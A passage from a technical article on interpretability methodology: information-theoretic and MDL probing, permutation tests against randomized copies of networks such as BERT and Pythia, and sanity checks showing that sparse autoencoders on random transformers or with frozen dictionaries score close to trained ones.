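H(T) is the uncertainty about the label in bits, and H(T | R) is the uncertainty left once the activations are known. A probe's average prediction error, measured in bits, is never lower than H(T | R), so subtracting that error from H(T) gives a lower bound on the information. The most accurate probe gives the tightest bound. On this view, restricting the probe only makes the estimate worse. They also pointed out that the ideal solution to a control task is a lookup table, so choosing probes for selectivity favors those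 that are bad at memorizing, even though memorizing words is part of knowing a language.

They used the same mathematics to show that BERT's activations contain exactly as much information about syntax as the original sentence. Processing a sentence cannot add information about the label, and a network that gives different activations for different sentences doesn't lose any. The proof does not depend on training, so it also covers a random network that keeps its inputs distinct. A perfect probe would give both networks the same score, so mutual information cannot show what training added.

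Their measurements support this. In English, the uncertainty about a word's part of speech was 3.61 bits. A strong probe reduced it to 0.23 bits using BERT and to 0.39 bits using fastText, which gives each word one fixed vector regardless of context. BERT did better than fastText in only five of eleven languages. In Turkish, its estimate was 4.2% worse than fastText's. The true value cannot be worse, because BERT's activations also identify the word, but the probes had too little data to extract all the information. Pimentel and colleagues concluded that researchers should define and measure ease of extraction.

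Voita and Titov (2020), in *Information-Theoretic Probing with Minimum Description Length*, had just proposed a way to do this. Suppose that a sender has both the activations and the labels, a receiver has only the activations, and the sender wants to transmit the labels in as few bits as possible. The sender transmits the labels for the first 0.1% of the data without compression. Both sides then train the same probe on that part, and the sender uses its predictions to compress the next part. They retrain on everything sent so far and continue until the receiver has all the labels. The total is

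L = t₁ log₂ K − Σ log₂ p(next block of labels),

where t₁ is the number of labels in the first part, K is the number of possible labels, and p is the probability that the latest probe assigns to the correct labels. If the pattern is simple, the probe learns it early and the total stays small. If the probe has to memorize, it pays for many labels before it predicts well.

At ELMo's first layer, the description length was 96 kilobits for the real part-of-speech tags and 515 kilobits for the random tags, while accuracy differed much less (97.5% and 91.9%). With ELMo's word vectors alone, 8 of 10 probe designs were more accurate on the random tags than on the real ones, but the description length was shorter for the real tags in all 10.

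Voita and Titov then replaced the weights above ELMo's word vectors with random matrices. Some of their results, in accuracy and kilobits, were:

| Task | Word vectors only | Random first layer | Trained first layer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Part of speech | 91.3%, 462 | 95.7%, 294 | 97.8%, 192 |
| Phrase type | 75.9%, 1,149 | 77.6%, 1,081 | 86.4%, 570 |
| Dependency type | 80.9%, 175 | 90.3%, 106 | 94.0%, 74 |

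The random layer achieves a similar share of the trained layer's improvement over the word vectors whether measured by accuracy or description length, although it looks much worse in raw kilobits than in raw accuracy. For parts of speech, it achieves 68% of the trained layer's gain in accuracy and 62% of its saving in bits. The shares are 72% and 68% for dependency types, but only 16% and 12% for phrase types. Description length is the more stable measure, but it still needs a random-network baseline. For parts of speech and dependency types, much of what looks like learned syntax comes from giving the probe access to neighboring words, which random weights do almost as well as trained ones.

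### Encoded information and used information

Even if a probe is much more accurate on a trained network than on a random one, this does not show that the trained network uses the probed property. For example, a probe might predict sentiment from the activations of a network trained to sort reviews by length, even though sentiment does not affect that network's answers.

In *Probing the Probing Paradigm* (2020), Ravichander and colleagues tested this by comparing networks whose training task required a grammatical property, such as verb tense or the number of the subject, with networks whose task did not. In one version, the networks learned their word vectors from scratch, so they could not inherit the property from vectors trained on other text. Probes recovered the property about equally well from both kinds of network.

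Testing whether a network uses a property requires an intervention. In *Amnesic Probing*, Elazar, Ravfogel and colleagues (2020) removed properties such as part of speech from BERT's activations and measured how well it could still predict words. If BERT relies on a property, removing that property should make its predictions worse. They found that a property's probing score did not correlate with its importance for the task.

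In the three-number example, the sentiment probe reads the activations along the direction (3, 2, −4). To remove this direction, the experimenter subtracts the part of each activation vector that lies along it, which turns "superb film" into about (2.07, 1.38, 2.24) and "tedious film" into about (1.93, 0.62, 1.76). The probe now returns 0 for both, but the second number still differs, so a new probe could separate the reviews again. The experimenter therefore has to repeat the step until no linear probe beats guessing, and even then a nonlinear probe might succeed. Removing any direction can also reduce performance somewhat, and removing sentiment may remove correlated properties too. A drop in performance therefore means little until researchers compare it with the drop from removing the same number of random directions.

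Méloux and colleagues describe the underlying mistake as a mismatch between estimand and claim, in which researchers measure whether a classifier can read a concept from a network and then report that the network computes it. They expect comparisons with null models to catch much of this, and ran such a comparison for probes on the language models BERT and Pythia, using 100 randomized networks.

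## A significance test against randomized copies of the network

A trained network's margin over a random one is hard to judge without knowing how much random networks' scores vary. A three-point lead is impressive if random networks always score within half a point of each other, but not if their scores range over ten points. Méloux and colleagues therefore proposed a significance test that compares the trained network with many random ones. The test works with any interpretability method whose explanations can be scored, though they have tried it only on probes.

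### How the test works

The researcher first chooses a statistic T, a number that is higher when the explanation fits better. T could be a probe's accuracy on new sentences, a circuit's faithfulness, or the correlation between a saliency map's scores and the measured effect of changing each part of the input. The researcher then runs the explanation method on the trained network and records the observed value of T.

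The next step is to create B null networks, for instance B copies of the architecture with freshly drawn random weights, and to run the whole method on each of them. For a probe, this means training a new probe on each copy's activations. The researcher then counts the null scores that are at least as high as the observed one and computes

p = (1 + count) / (B + 1).

Suppose a probe on the trained network gets 74% of new sentences right, and probes on 3 of 100 random networks get 74% or more. Then p = 4/101, about 0.04, which is significant at the 0.05 level. If probes on 5 random networks had reached 74%, p would be 6/101, about 0.06, and the result would not be significant.

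The formula relies on a symmetry called exchangeability. The null hypothesis is that the network under study is another draw from the random process that produced the null networks. If so, the observed score is equally likely to have any rank among the B + 1 scores. The p-value is that rank, counted from the highest score, divided by B + 1. With 100 null networks, the chance of ranking in the top five is 5/101, just under 5%. The test is valid for any B and any distribution of scores. Ties make it stricter because the formula counts them against the explanation.

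Phipson and Smyth (2010), in *Permutation P-values Should Never Be Zero*, show that leaving out the two ones and using the plain fraction count/B produces too many false positives. When the null hypothesis is true, the count is equally likely to be any whole number from 0 to B. With B = 100, the six counts from 0 to 5 give a fraction of 0.05 or less, so the false-positive rate is 6/101, or 5.9%. With B = 20, it is 2/21, or 9.5%, almost twice the intended 5%.

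The plain fraction can also be exactly zero, which no correction for multiple tests can change. Phipson and Smyth give an example from genetics in which researchers test 30,000 genes, using 1,000 random rearrangements of the data for each. Even if no gene had any effect, about 30 would get a p-value of zero and remain significant after every correction. *Exact testing with random permutations* (2014) supplies the formal conditions and proofs. It also suggests an intuitive reading of the extra one as the original data, counted as one of the possible arrangements.

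Exchangeability fails if the researcher treats the trained network differently from the random ones. For example, BERT has 13 sets of activations to probe, one from its embeddings (the vectors that represent the words before the first layer) and one from each of its 12 layers. If the researcher probes all 13 in the trained network, keeps the best and compares it with the same set in the random networks, the trained network gets 13 chances to do well and each random network gets only one. To treat the networks alike, the researcher has to pick the best set separately in each random network. The same applies to tuning the probe or choosing how to clean the data.

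A formula for how much scores vary by chance can miss variation that the analysis itself introduces. *When and Why Do Linear Bias Probes Fail?* (2026) starts from a theoretical value for how much a probe's score should vary when there is nothing to find. When the researchers ran their entire procedure on noise unrelated to the labels, the uncorrected test gave too many false positives. One reason was that cross-validation, which tests on each part of the data in turn after training on the others, made the scores vary more than the theory predicted. The researchers therefore multiplied the expected spread by 1.4, which brought the measured false-positive rate down to 5% or less in the relevant settings. Running the whole method on randomized copies of the network builds this kind of variation into the comparison.

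### Sentiment, grammar and geography

Méloux and colleagues tried the test on three probing tasks. They used 20 randomized networks per task in the first version of their paper and 100 in the revised version.

For the sentiment task, they used the IMDb film reviews again, this time with 1,000 sentences. They averaged the activations in each layer of BERT over the words of a sentence, trained a linear probe to predict the label from the average, and scored the probe by tenfold cross-validation. They then repeated this with fully randomized copies of BERT. Probes on every trained layer did much better than chance, but none did significantly better than the probes on the randomized copies, although the margin over those copies grew clearly toward the later layers.

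The grammar task was part-of-speech tagging on 500 sentences from CoNLL-2003, a standard collection of news text. The simple rule used for comparison always chose the most common tag. Accuracy peaked in BERT's middle layers, and only those layers were significantly better than the random networks. Even those layers beat the random networks by much less than they beat the simple rule. This matches the older finding that random networks do well at tagging but training still helps.

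The geography task used Pythia-160m, a small language model with 160 million weights, and a dataset of place names from around the world. Wes Gurnee and Max Tegmark had released the dataset with a 2024 paper on how language models represent space and time. Méloux and colleagues averaged the model's activations over the tokens (words or word fragments) in each name, then used linear regression to predict latitude and longitude from these averages. They scored the regression by R², the share of the variation in the coordinates that the predictions account for. An R² of 1 is perfect, and 0 is no better than always predicting the average location.

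In this task the randomized networks kept Pythia's trained embeddings and had random weights only in the blocks, the layers above the embeddings. The embeddings alone gave an R² of about 0.45, which random blocks lowered to about 0.38 at the last layer. (The first version of the paper printed 0.12 for the embeddings, which cannot be right if random blocks reduce the figure to 0.38.) The trained blocks did slightly better than the random ones, and the difference was significant in the final layers, with a Z of about 25.

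Z is the difference between the observed score and the average null score, divided by the standard deviation of the null scores. Z can be large even when the improvement is small. For example, if the standard deviation of R² across random networks were about 0.002, a gain of 0.05 over their average would give a Z of about 25.

Méloux and colleagues' test does not establish their conclusion that Pythia learns to encode space beyond what its embeddings already contain. The blocks have skip connections, so they can pass their input on almost unchanged. A trained network that did only this would keep the embeddings' R² of about 0.45 and easily beat the random blocks at 0.38. To support the conclusion, the later layers need an R² above 0.45.

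Barenholtz (2026), in *World Properties without World Models*, made that comparison with Pythia-2.8B, a larger model from the same family, on the same dataset of 39,585 places. The embeddings, averaged over a name's tokens, gave an R² of 0.52 for latitude and 0.60 for longitude. A later layer, selected without using the test data, gave 0.76 and 0.79. The larger model's blocks therefore do add a good deal. Gurnee and Tegmark had started probing at the first block, so their results could not show how much was already available in the embeddings.

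### Choosing what to randomize

The geography task shows that the conclusion depends on which parts of the network stay trained. Méloux and colleagues list several null models, which suit different questions:

| Null model | What it preserves | Question |
|---|---|---|
| Fully random weights | The architecture and the inputs | Does the score depend on training at all? |
| Random blocks | The trained embeddings | Do trained blocks do better than random ones? |
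| One re-initialized block | All other trained weights | Does the training of this block matter? |
| Random rotation of the activations | Distances between activation vectors | Does the result depend on individual neurons? |
| Shuffled labels | The trained network and its activations | Are the activations related to the labels at all? |
| Partly trained checkpoint | What the network had learned by then | Did the result appear later in training? |

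Shuffling the labels takes the least computation of these, since the researcher can reuse the activations and only has to retrain the probe. *Linear representations of grammaticality in neural language models* (2026) uses it to decide whether a probe can tell grammatical sentences from ungrammatical ones. With a dataset of 2,000 sentences, for example, the researchers train the probe on 1,600 and test it on the other 400. They repeat this with different random splits, then train a second set of probes on shuffled labels. A probe succeeds if its accuracy is on average at least 5% higher than that of the shuffled version, and the difference is significant after correcting for multiple tests. The minimum margin is sensible because, with enough random splits, even a trivial difference can become significant.

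But this procedure would not detect the problem with the random BERT. Its activations really are related to sentiment, so a probe trained on the true labels would beat one trained on shuffled labels. Shuffling the labels can rule out chance as the explanation for the probe's success, but only a comparison with a randomized network can show whether the network's training contributed to it.

Random rotations suit a narrower purpose, which is testing claims about single neurons. A rotation turns all the activation vectors together, so it mixes the neurons (the individual numbers in each vector) but preserves every distance. A linear probe can give the same output after the rotation if its weights are rotated too. For example, if an activation vector is (3, 1) and the probe's weights are (2, −1), the output is 2 × 3 − 1 × 1 = 5. A quarter turn changes the activations to (−1, 3), and a probe with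 weights (1, 2) again returns 5. The rotation also preserves the overall size of the weights, so the usual penalty on large weights makes no difference. Every rotated copy would get the same score as the original, and p would be 1 however much the network had learned. But if one neuron tracks sentiment much better than any single number does after a random rotation, then there is something special about that neuron, and not just about the activation space as a whole.

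Re-initializing one block also requires caution because the blocks above it were trained on the original block's outputs, and a random replacement sends them activations unlike any in training. The score at the end of the network could then drop because of this disruption, even if the replaced block had nothing to do with the property under study. Partly trained checkpoints avoid this problem because all their blocks were trained together, but they rarely provide enough independent draws for a test. A single checkpoint means B = 1, so p can never fall below 1/2, and ten checkpoints from one training run are not independent because they are stages of the same network. For checkpoints, plotting the score over the course of training is more informative than a p-value.

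Other baselines use no network. *How High Is 0.6?* (Garg, 2026) calculates what a set of simple regression models can predict from the text alone and calls this the floor. For the world place names, the floor comes from counting runs of two to four characters, such as the "burg" in Hamburg, and has an R² of 0.61, well above the 0.45 that Méloux and colleagues got from Pythia's embeddings. The two figures are only loosely comparable, because Garg's floor can use nonlinear models as well as linear ones. Still, a network could clearly outperform its random copies on this task and predict location less accurately than a good model based only on spelling.

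Garg then expresses a probe's score as a share of the available room for improvement,

(score − floor) / (ceiling − floor),

where the ceiling is the best score possible from the full input. Gurnee and Tegmark's best probe on world places, using the language model Llama-2, had an R² of 0.91. With a floor of 0.61 and a ceiling of 1, this gives 0.30/0.39, or 77%. Their result therefore holds up well on a world scale. For places within New York City it does not. The floor there was 0.33, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.29 to 0.37, while the published probes scored 0.22 and 0.36. Borough names and numbers in the text could account for scores like these.

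A floor can also show that one version of a claim has better support than another. Earlier researchers had trained a network on moves in the board game Othello, in which a move can flip the opponent's discs, and probed it for the state of the board. A linear probe for whether each square was black, white or empty was right 74% of the time. Garg's floor, which uses who placed each disc but ignores flips, reached 80%. When other researchers changed the labels to "mine", "theirs" and "empty", a linear probe scored 99% against a floor of 81%, which is strong evidence that the network tracks the flips.

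The choice of baseline can reverse a conclusion. *Explanation Multiplicity* (2026) reports that circuits found in a network appeared less stable than random circuits overall, but more stable when the comparison held circuit size fixed.

### How many random networks are enough

Méloux and colleagues say that B need not be large, since the test is valid for any B and the smallest possible p-value, 1/(B + 1), is already below 0.05 when B = 20. A small B does keep false positives under control, but it makes the test more likely to miss real differences. Suppose that only 2% of random networks would score as high as the trained one. With B = 20, the result is significant only if none of the 20 scores that high, which has a probability of 0.98^20, or about 67%. With B = 100, the result is significant if up to four score that high, which has a probability of about 95%.

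Testing several layers makes the limit on p-values more serious. A Bonferroni correction for BERT's 13 layers lowers the threshold to 0.05/13, or about 0.0038. With B = 100, the smallest possible p-value is 1/101, or about 0.0099, so no layer could pass, even if it beat every random network by 25 standard deviations. 1/(B + 1) must be no larger than 0.05/13, which requires at least 259 random networks. Testing each of the 768 neurons in each of BERT's 12 layers separately would require at least 184,319.

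Controlling the false discovery rate is less demanding. The usual procedure sorts the 13 p-values from smallest to largest and finds the last one that is no larger than 0.05 × k/13, where k is its position in the list. That layer and all those before it count as discoveries. With B = 100, the smallest possible p-value is 0.0099, so one or two layers can never pass on their own. Three layers with that p-value would pass, because 0.05 × 3/13 is about 0.0115.

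Researchers can avoid the correction by including the search over layers in the statistic. For each network, they would measure how many standard deviations each layer's score lies above that layer's average, and keep only the highest value. As long as they compute the averages and standard deviations from all 101 networks, including the trained one, the scores stay exchangeable. They then need only one test instead of 13, and 100 random networks are enough. However, a significant result applies to the search as a whole, and an individual layer counts as significant only if its value exceeds those of the random networks' best layers.

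The amount of computation needed for more draws depends on the null model. With full randomization, the researcher has to run all the sentences through each random copy and train new probes on the results, but doesn't have to train any new networks. With 100 copies, 13 layers and tenfold cross-validation, that means training 13,000 probes. This is manageable for linear probes on BERT, but if a method takes hours to explain a single network, 20 draws may be the realistic choice. Rotations and shuffled labels need much less computation because they reuse activations that the researcher has already computed.

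### Reading the result

A test at the 0.05 level gives a significant result in up to 5% of cases where the null hypothesis is true, so a fresh random network put in place of the trained one would pass about one time in twenty. Méloux and colleagues therefore go too far when they write that no dead-salmon artifacts can remain if the null networks have fully random weights. If 13 layers were independent and tested without a correction, the chance that at least one passes would rise to as much as 49%. The chance is lower in practice because the layers of a network resemble each other. The test is still much better than comparing a probe with guessing, which a random network can pass almost every time.

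A significant result shows that the trained network scores higher than random ones usually do, but not why. In the geography task, Barenholtz found that most of what probes recover is which country a place is in, so a high score does not establish that the network has learned a map. Predicting the average coordinates of a place's true country gives an R² of 0.96 for latitude and 0.97 for longitude. Within countries, the predictions from Pythia-2.8B correlated only weakly with the true positions, at 0.20 and 0.12. When Barenholtz trained the probes without any places from one continent and tested them on that continent, the predictions were worse than using the continent's average location. The same happened with Llama-2-7B.

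Language models could learn to sort places by country from which words tend to occur together. Barenholtz averaged ready-made word vectors, which record only this information, and obtained an R² of 0.50 to 0.59 for the place names. Vectors for whole Wikipedia articles gave an R² of 0.79, about the same as for Pythia-2.8B, but they had the advantage of distinguishing between places that share a name. These results show that an R² this high does not require a map, but they don't rule out that the language model has one, and Barenholtz does not claim that they do.

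A p-value also does not show whether the network uses what the probe finds. *Understanding AI from the Inside* treats probing mainly as a way to generate hypotheses, which researchers should then test by changing activations. It also recommends checking results with different random seeds and data splits, and reporting the trend across layers as well as the highest score.

On sentiment, no single layer of BERT was significantly better than the random networks, but the margin grew toward the end of the network. A researcher could test this trend directly by using the difference between the late and early layers as the statistic T. If random networks seldom show such a rise, the trend could be significant even though no single layer is.

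Despite the sentiment result, BERT's activations do contain information about sentiment, since the probes beat guessing. The test showed no clear advantage over random networks for linear probes on averaged activations, but a different probe might show one. Training can also change a network greatly and lower the probe's score, as it did when Conneau and colleagues used probes to identify the words in a sentence. Such a result would give a p-value near 1, because the test counts only null scores at least as high as the observed one.

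The null scores all come from the same sentences, so they vary only because the random networks differ. The trained network's accuracy would change somewhat on another 1,000 film reviews, with a standard error of about 1.3 percentage points if the accuracy is near 80%. To estimate how much training added, the researcher also has to resample the sentences and recompute the difference between the trained and random networks' scores each time. Méloux and colleagues recommend this resampling and point out that it can reuse stored activations.

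## Sparse autoencoders on random transformers and with random dictionaries

A probe looks for a property the researcher has named in advance. A sparse autoencoder (SAE) needs no labels, but someone must then interpret each direction in its dictionary. Researchers usually judge an SAE by how accurately it reconstructs the activations and how well its features can be described in words. Both kinds of measure give similar results for trained networks and networks with random weights, and some also give similar results for fully trained SAEs and SAEs that are largely random.

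### How an SAE splits up an activation

Let x be an activation vector with n numbers. The SAE's encoder computes

z = f(W_enc x + b_enc),

a list of m numbers, where m is much larger than n and the function f turns most of them into zero. The decoder then tries to rebuild x from the few that remain:

x̂ = W_dec z + b_dec.

Each column of W_dec is a direction in activation space. A feature is one of these directions together with its entry in z, which measures how strongly the direction is present. Training adjusts both sets of weights to reduce

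‖x − x̂‖² + λ Σ|z_j|,

where the first term is the reconstruction error and the second penalizes large or numerous feature activations. A TopK SAE drops the penalty and keeps only the k largest entries of z. BatchTopK applies the same limit to a whole batch of inputs, so some inputs can use more features than others, and JumpReLU learns a separate threshold for each feature.

Suppose the dictionary holds the directions a = (1, 0), b = (0, 1) and c = (0.6, 0.8), and the activation is (1.2, 1.6). The decoder can rebuild the activation exactly as either 1.2a + 1.6b or 2c. The penalty is 2.8λ for the first and 2λ for the second, so training favors 2c. Researchers hope that the network also built the activation from a few directions like c. According to the superposition hypothesis, networks build activations this way, which lets a layer represent more concepts than it has dimensions.

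The usual measure of reconstruction is explained variance, which is R² computed for the rebuilt activations.

### Scoring features with a language model

An SAE can have more than 100,000 features, too many for people to describe by hand, so researchers have automated the process. For each feature, software collects the passages in which it is most active, and a language model writes a short description of what they have in common. To score the description, a language model uses it to predict where the feature is active in test passages. In detection scoring, the model predicts whether each passage activates the feature. In fuzzing, the model sees passages with certain words marked and judges whether the feature was active on those words.

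The score is the accuracy of these predictions or their AUROC, and guessing would score 0.5. A high score means the description predicts when the feature is active. It doesn't mean that the network uses the feature or that the feature is interesting. A feature that is active only on the word "papers" should get a nearly perfect score.

### SAEs trained on random networks

In *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025) trained SAEs on Pythia language models with between 70 million and 6.9 billion weights. Pythia models are transformers, the architecture behind nearly all current language models. They used five versions of each:

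| Version | Embeddings | Other weights |
|---|---|---|
| Trained | Trained | Trained |
| Step 0 | Pythia's original random starting values | Pythia's original random starting values |
| Re-randomized, including embeddings | Random, matched to the trained weights | Random, matched to the trained weights |
| Re-randomized, excluding embeddings | Trained | Random, matched to the trained weights |
| Noise control | Fresh random noise each time a token occurs | Trained |

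"Matched" means that each random weight matrix has the same mean and variance as the trained one it replaces. In the noise control, a word gets a different vector every time it appears, so the network receives no usable information about the text and automated scores should be close to chance.

Heap and colleagues trained a TopK SAE with k = 32 on 100 million tokens of web text for every layer of the small models and every fourth layer of the largest. Each SAE's dictionary had 64 times as many features as the activations had dimensions. They then scored 100 randomly chosen features per SAE, using the 70-billion-parameter Llama 3.1 to write the descriptions and make the predictions.

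The fuzzing scores for all three randomized versions were much closer to the trained model's than to the noise control's. Detection scores showed the same pattern. Scores fell from early to late layers in the models with up to 410 million weights, but not overall in the 1-billion-weight model. In the largest model, the trained version's scores seemed to fall in the later layers. Scores rose with model size for every version except the noise control. Heap and colleagues suspected that the features of larger SAEs are more specific and therefore easier to describe.

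Explained variance and the other reconstruction measures were also broadly similar. The re-randomized models resembled the trained one more closely than the step-0 models did, probably because re-randomization preserved the size of the weights. Another common measure is how much worse a model predicts text when its activations are replaced with their reconstructions. This makes no sense for a random network, which can't predict text even with its original activations.

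Training the SAEs on a billion tokens gave qualitatively similar results for the two models tested this way. Very small SAEs trained on Pythia-1B, with k = 4 and only twice as many features as the activation had dimensions, reconstructed the activations clearly worse but got about the same automated scores. The score therefore does not reflect a large difference between SAEs, nor the difference between networks.

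### Features for single words

The example features explain much of this. Heap and colleagues show nine features from the randomized versions of the largest model, and in its top passages each one activates on a single word or word fragment, such as "papers", "tasks", "small" or "Fest". A random network gives each word its own vector at the input, and skip connections carry that vector to later layers, so an SAE can presumably find it at any layer. In the noise control, no word has a consistent vector, and the scores collapse.

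The descriptions can make such features sound more sophisticated than they are. One feature in layer 20 of a fully random network activated on "Stark" in "Starkville", "Stark Raving Solutions" and "Tony Stark". The language model described it as representing nouns for individuals or entities that possess or have authority over something. By contrast, a feature in layer 8 of the trained model activated on "Development" and "Authority" in passages about economic development, and its description mentioned economic concepts and growth.

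To measure this difference, Heap and colleagues used token entropy,

H = −Σ p_v log p_v,

where p_v is the share of a feature's total activation that falls on token v, over the passages used to write the description. A feature active only on "papers" has an entropy of 0. One spread evenly over eight tokens has an entropy of log 8, or about 2.1.

In the trained models, entropy rose from layer to layer, as expected if later layers represent ideas that many different words can express. In the randomized models, it was generally lower and did not show this growth. Entropy was highest in the noise control, so high entropy alone does not indicate abstraction. It is more informative when combined with the automated scores. In the largest model, features of the randomized versions had lower scores the more tokens they covered. Only the trained version also had features that covered many tokens and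 still matched their descriptions, a group that is hidden when the scores of all 100 features are averaged.

Earlier experiments had found differences between trained and random networks. In Anthropic's first SAE paper (2023), Trenton Bricken and colleagues trained an SAE on a one-layer transformer with random weights. *Can somebody ELI5 how much I should update on the recent SAE*, an online discussion of the Heap results, quotes their findings. Many features responded to single tokens, such as "span", "file" and "nature". Others, which Bricken and colleagues could not sensibly interpret, were active on seemingly arbitrary parts of recognizable contexts such as computer code. They concluded that training gives the activations a richer structure than the distribution of words alone would.

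Adam Karvonen and colleagues (2024) reached a similar conclusion with transformers trained on chess games. Because the board position is known at every move, they could check features against facts such as "there is a knight on f3" without asking a language model to describe the features. SAEs on trained chess models recovered these facts better than SAEs on random ones.

These results conflict with Heap and colleagues' less than they seem to, because the studies used different measures. Bricken and colleagues read the features and Karvonen and colleagues compared them with known facts, while a feature for "papers" gets a perfect automated score. Several participants in the online discussion made this point, and one expected features from random networks to be much worse even where the scores agree. Heap and colleagues now conclude something similar. Their paper first circulated under the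 title *Sparse Autoencoders Can Interpret Randomly Initialized Transformers*. In the later version, they fault the metrics and explicitly do not claim that SAEs fail to find anything learned.

Some methods of finding features give different results on random networks. *The Signs Were Always There* (2026) searches for features in a network's raw activations, without training an SAE. In randomly initialized models, none of 175 candidate features reached the required score in Qwen 3.5-4B or Gemma 3-4B, and 11 did in Mistral 7B. A separate search without labels found one feature in 600 attempts across the three models, and it grouped tokens with no obvious connection, such as "widely", "itched" and "installed".

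### Whether random layers preserve or create sparse structure

Single-word features suggest that the SAE is finding structure already in the text. Heap and colleagues considered two explanations. The input may already be a sparse sum of directions, and random layers may preserve that sparsity, or random layers may make their output sparser regardless of the input.

Preservation is easy to derive for one matrix. Let the input be x = Dz + ε, where z is a sparse list of coefficients, the columns of D are the directions and ε is a little noise. Multiplying by a weight matrix W gives

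Wx = (WD)z + Wε.

The directions change from the columns of D to those of WD, but the coefficients z stay the same, so they are just as sparse. An SAE can learn the new directions as easily as the old ones.

To test the other explanation, Heap and colleagues generated artificial data from 512 directions in 256 dimensions, with about five active at a time. They passed the data through a random two-layer network and trained SAEs on the inputs and the outputs. They repeated this with Gaussian noise that had the same mean and spread. At a given level of explained variance, the SAEs encoded the structured inputs much more sparsely than the noise. This difference nearly disappeared at the output, because the random network's output was fairly sparse for both kinds of input. Pretrained word vectors could also be encoded more sparsely after passing through a random network.

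So both effects exist, at least in small networks, but Heap and colleagues leave open which one dominates in random transformers. The two effects probably influence different scores. Sparsity created by random layers could improve reconstruction, but a description can predict a feature only if the feature tracks something in the text. The noise control's near-chance scores suggest that automated interpretability depends mostly on the network's input.

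### Random directions in a trained network

Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026), in *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, left the language model alone and restricted the SAE. They compared fully trained SAEs with three baselines:

- **Frozen decoder:** the dictionary directions keep their random starting values, and only the encoder and biases learn.
- **Frozen encoder:** the encoder weights stay random, so each feature responds to a random pattern. The SAE learns only the activation thresholds and the decoder.
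- **Soft-frozen decoder:** the encoder learns freely, and each dictionary direction can move as long as its cosine similarity with its random starting direction stays at 0.8 or more.

The SAEs were trained on 500 million tokens, using layers 12 and 19 of Gemma-2-2B and layer 16 of Llama-3-8B. Each Gemma dictionary had 73,728 features.

Besides explained variance and automated interpretability, they used two tests from the *SAEBench* suite (Karvonen, Rager and colleagues, 2025). In sparse probing, the researcher picks the single feature that best separates examples of a concept, such as positive reviews, from other examples, and trains a probe on that feature alone. In causal editing, the researcher replaces some of the feature values for "Paris" with those for "Tokyo". The edit succeeds if the model now places Paris in Japan but still gives French as the language spoken there. The editing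 score is the average of how often the intended fact changes and how often the other facts stay the same.

The paper's summary reports that the baselines match trained SAEs on interpretability (0.87 against 0.90), probing (0.69 against 0.72) and editing (0.73 against 0.72). These figures do not all belong to the same baseline. For BatchTopK SAEs on layer 12 of Gemma, with an average of 160 active features, the full results were:

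| SAE | Explained variance | Probing, one feature | Probing, five features | Editing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fully trained | 0.852 | 0.721 | 0.849 | 0.720 |
| Soft-frozen decoder | 0.785 | 0.659 | 0.723 | 0.728 |
| Frozen decoder | 0.570 | 0.692 | 0.797 | 0.554 |
| Frozen encoder | 0.475 | 0.638 | 0.731 | 0.641 |

No single baseline matches the trained SAE on everything. The probing figure comes from the frozen decoder, which does badly at editing, and the editing figure comes from the soft-frozen decoder, which does worse at probing. The frozen decoder also used some information about real activations, because Korznikov and colleagues drew its directions at random from a distribution with the same covariance. When the directions were drawn uniformly instead, its explained variance fell to 0.430.

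The editing score should be compared with 0.5, because an edit that changes nothing gets 0 for the intended fact and 1 for the others, and the score averages the two. In the Llama experiment, one frozen SAE had an explained variance of 0 and probing accuracy at the guessing rate, yet it scored 0.485 for editing, close to the fully trained SAE's 0.527. On layer 19 of Gemma, every version scored between 0.49 and 0.52. In these two settings the test could hardly have distinguished a good SAE from a useless one, so similar scores are weak evidence that the SAEs are equally good. Layer 12 is more informative. There the trained SAE scores 0.22 above 0.5, the frozen encoder 0.14 and the frozen decoder only 0.05, but the soft-frozen decoder equals the trained SAE.

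Korznikov and colleagues also ran significance tests, using three random seeds per version. The trained SAE was significantly better in all 30 comparisons of explained variance, 21 of 30 for probing and 20 of 30 for editing. A test with three seeds can easily miss a real difference, so the other comparisons do not show that the versions are equal. Most of the baselines can fairly be called "competitive", but it is too strong to say they "match" the trained SAE. The small margins still make it hard to cite a high score as proof that an SAE has found a network's true features.

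Flaws in the metrics may partly explain these results. Chanin's *Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?* (2026) audited the metrics in SAEBench by scoring the same SAE repeatedly with different seeds, comparing scores with the ground truth on synthetic data, and checking whether scores separate SAEs at different stages of training. Two metrics that Korznikov and colleagues had not used failed more than one of these checks, and the rest were noisier and worse at distinguishing between SAEs than researchers had assumed. Noisy metrics tend to show a small gap between good and poor SAEs.

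### How much a frozen SAE can still learn

The soft-frozen decoder gets the best results of the three baselines, and it is also the least random. A direction with a cosine similarity of 0.8 to its starting point w can be written as

d = 0.8w + 0.6u,

where u is any direction at right angles to w. Training is free to choose u, so d can have a cosine similarity of 0.6 with almost any feature in the network. In Gemma's 2,304 dimensions, two unrelated directions typically have a cosine similarity of about 0.02. Korznikov and colleagues describe the permitted changes as vanishingly small, but 0.6 is a large, learned overlap.

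They calculate that the chance of an arbitrary feature direction lying within the permitted distance of any of the 73,728 starting points is below 10^−315. This rules out close matches, with a cosine of 0.8 or more, but not partial ones. Partial matches may be enough, because the encoder can learn exactly when each feature should be active.

A stricter limit would leave less room for this objection. Korznikov and colleagues tried a minimum similarity of 0.95, which reduces the learned component from 0.6 to about 0.31. Explained variance fell to 0.691, probing to 0.637 and editing to 0.681. Most of the editing score therefore remains with a much smaller learned component, although that component is not zero.

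Automated interpretability scores depend on when a feature is active, not on its decoder direction, so the encoder matters most. The soft-frozen SAE's score of 0.88 is unsurprising because its encoder was trained without restriction. The frozen encoder is the better baseline here because it makes the activation patterns random. Only about 30% of its features scored above 0.7, a clear difference in favor of training, but thousands of random patterns in a trained network still have descriptions that predict them reasonably well.

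Korznikov and colleagues introduced the soft-frozen baseline because they suspected that ordinary SAEs also barely move their directions. After 5% of training, one JumpReLU SAE had reached an explained variance of 0.80, against a final 0.86, while most of its directions were still close to their starting points. They call this lazy training. *Comparing Sparsified MLPs and Transcoders* (2026) reports more mixed results for transcoders, which resemble SAEs but predict a layer's output from its input. In TopK transcoders on Gemma 3 4B, features that corresponded to single neurons of the network had lost all similarity to their random starting directions by the end of training. The other features had a median similarity of 0.48, with values spread almost evenly over the whole range. An average over the dictionary would therefore hide the difference between features that are clearly learned and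 those that may be mostly left over from initialization.

### A test with known features

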